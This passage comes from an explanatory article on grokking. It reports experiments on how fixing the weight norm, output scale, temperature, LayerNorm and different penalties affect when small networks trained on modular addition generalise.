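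Truong and colleagues then tested a one-layer transformer with and without LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer. With LayerNorm, fixing the norm of any one group of weights caused at most about a twofold delay. Without LayerNorm, the delay again followed the exponential law, with an exponent of about 15. The median time rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the critical norm to 73,966 steps at 1.15 times.

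LayerNorm weakens the effect because it undoes changes in the size of its inputs, so the total norm of the weights gives little information about the network's function.

The delay also depended on the task. In sparse parity, where the answer is the product of a few of the inputs and the rest are irrelevant, holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the weight decay. In modular addition, it produced delays that no weight decay setting could match.

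### The scale of the outputs

Enlarging the weights of a network without LayerNorm also enlarges its outputs. Modular-addition networks usually train with cross-entropy loss, which turns the output scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. If the correct score leads each of 58 others by 10, the correct answer has a probability of 99.7%, and the gradient for its score is about 0.003. Multiplying all the scores by 1.5 leaves the answer the same but reduces that gradient to about 0.00002. Once the gradients from the training examples are this small, they do little to move the network towards a better rule. AdamW partly compensates for small gradients, so the delay in generalising need not grow in the same proportion as the gradients shrink.

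*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), a follow-up by the lead author of the fixed-norm study, separates the weight norm from the scale of the output scores. It divides the scores by a fixed number, called the temperature, before calculating the loss. Raising the temperature lowers the scale of the scores without changing the weight norm. The table gives medians over 12 runs with p = 59.

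| Norm, as a multiple of the critical norm | Temperature | Output scale | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

At the highest temperature, networks with the larger norm generalised slightly sooner than those at the critical norm. Matching the original output scale removed 83% of the added delay for p = 59 and 89% for p = 97, as estimated by interpolation. Temperature had almost no effect on how long the networks took to memorise the training set, so it did not simply speed up all learning.

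With squared-error loss, the correct outputs have fixed values, so the output scale barely changed with the temperature. Raising the norm by 15% still made training take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, compared with 3.4 times under cross-entropy. The cause of this effect is unknown.

The follow-up also tested whether the repeated rescaling, rather than the norm itself, was slowing the networks down. Truong trained each network until it had memorised the data, then copied it and continued training the copies at different fixed norms. For p = 59, copies held at their current norm took a median of 7,200 further steps to generalise, while those held at a norm 15% higher took 24,162. Both used the same rescaling rule, so the difference comes from the norm. Few experiments on constrained weights separate the effect of the limit from that of the update rule this clearly.

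The rescaling did have some cost. Copies trained without it took 4,225 steps, probably because their norm could fall.

Another check casts doubt on the results at the highest norms. At 1.25 times the critical norm, the computer rounded the probability of the correct answer to exactly 1 for 31% of the training examples. At that norm, networks trained at ordinary precision generalised after about 25,000 steps, but networks trained with more precise arithmetic had not generalised by 60,000. At 1.15 times the critical norm, the results at the two precisions agreed. The finding that networks generalise at every norm is therefore reliable only up to about 1.15 times the critical norm. The shared exponent was fitted over the same range.

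### Generalising while the norm rises

Grokking can occur without a fall in the L2 norm. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on modular addition with either an L1 penalty or a penalty on the sum of each matrix's singular values. The networks still generalised late, and their L2 norm rose under the L1 penalty.

A two-weight example shows how this can happen. The correct weights are (1, 0), and the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and output 2. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit it. Gradient descent from zero first reaches (0.8, 0.4), the shortest vector on that line. For a new input of (0, 1), these weights predict 0.4 instead of 0. A weak L1 penalty then moves the weights slowly along the line to a point very close to (1, 0). The L1 norm falls from 1.2 to about 1, while the L2 norm rises from 0.89 to about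 1. An L2 penalty would instead leave the weights close to (0.8, 0.4).

The shape of the penalty therefore matters more here than its effect on the overall size of the weights. Notsawo and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of penalty, the number of steps in the second phase is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty's strength. However, the slow movement in this phase leads to generalisation only if the penalty favours a property of the correct solution, such as sparse weights.

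Networks can also generalise with no weight decay while their norm rises. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a new network on modular addition with p = 107 to match the output probabilities of an earlier network, which had already generalised with p = 113. Given only 20% of the pairs, the new network generalised with these probabilities but not without them. The earlier network supplied information missing from the training examples, so other influences can replace a falling norm. The norm may still matter in ordinary training.

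### Copying the norm of a successful network

In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) tested whether the norm alone determines when a network generalises, using a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm and p = 97. Howe added a second loss that gave training pairs with the same answer similar internal representations. With this loss, 22 of 30 networks generalised within 50,000 epochs. Some generalised much sooner than ordinary networks, even though their norms rose to two or three times the usual level.

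Howe then recorded the norm at every epoch in 15 of these runs and imposed the same values on networks trained with the ordinary loss alone. None of these 15 networks generalised, including one that followed the norms of a network that had generalised in 9,800 epochs with the extra loss, about half the time needed without it.

The extra loss let the successful networks generalise at norms where ordinary training failed, which shows that the norm did not produce their results. Networks with such large norms might still generalise with longer ordinary training. For a transformer without LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found a hundredfold delay between 0.85 and 1.15 times the critical norm, so a network at twice its usual norm could easily need more than 50,000 epochs.

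Generalisation also depended on how the extra loss grouped the pairs. When Howe grouped them at random, none of 20 networks generalised. When he grouped them by difference instead of sum, 14 of 15 did, though typically no faster than ordinary networks. Differences and sums depend on the same periodic patterns in the numbers, so grouping by difference still encouraged features that the task needed.

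Fixing the norm helped once the useful features were available. With the original extra loss at full strength, 8 of 10 networks generalised, and the median speed-up over ordinary training was 1.25 times. When Howe also held the norm at 45, all 10 generalised and the median speed-up was 8.6 times.

In modular addition without LayerNorm, fixing the weight norm changes when a network generalises. Under cross-entropy loss, it does so mainly by changing the scale of the outputs. It does not determine which features the network learns, and these experiments give no evidence that it makes the final network more accurate. If training has to stop early, however, a delay can determine whether the network has generalised by then. The effect depends on a direct link between total weight norm and output scale, which most large language models lack because they contain normalisation layers.
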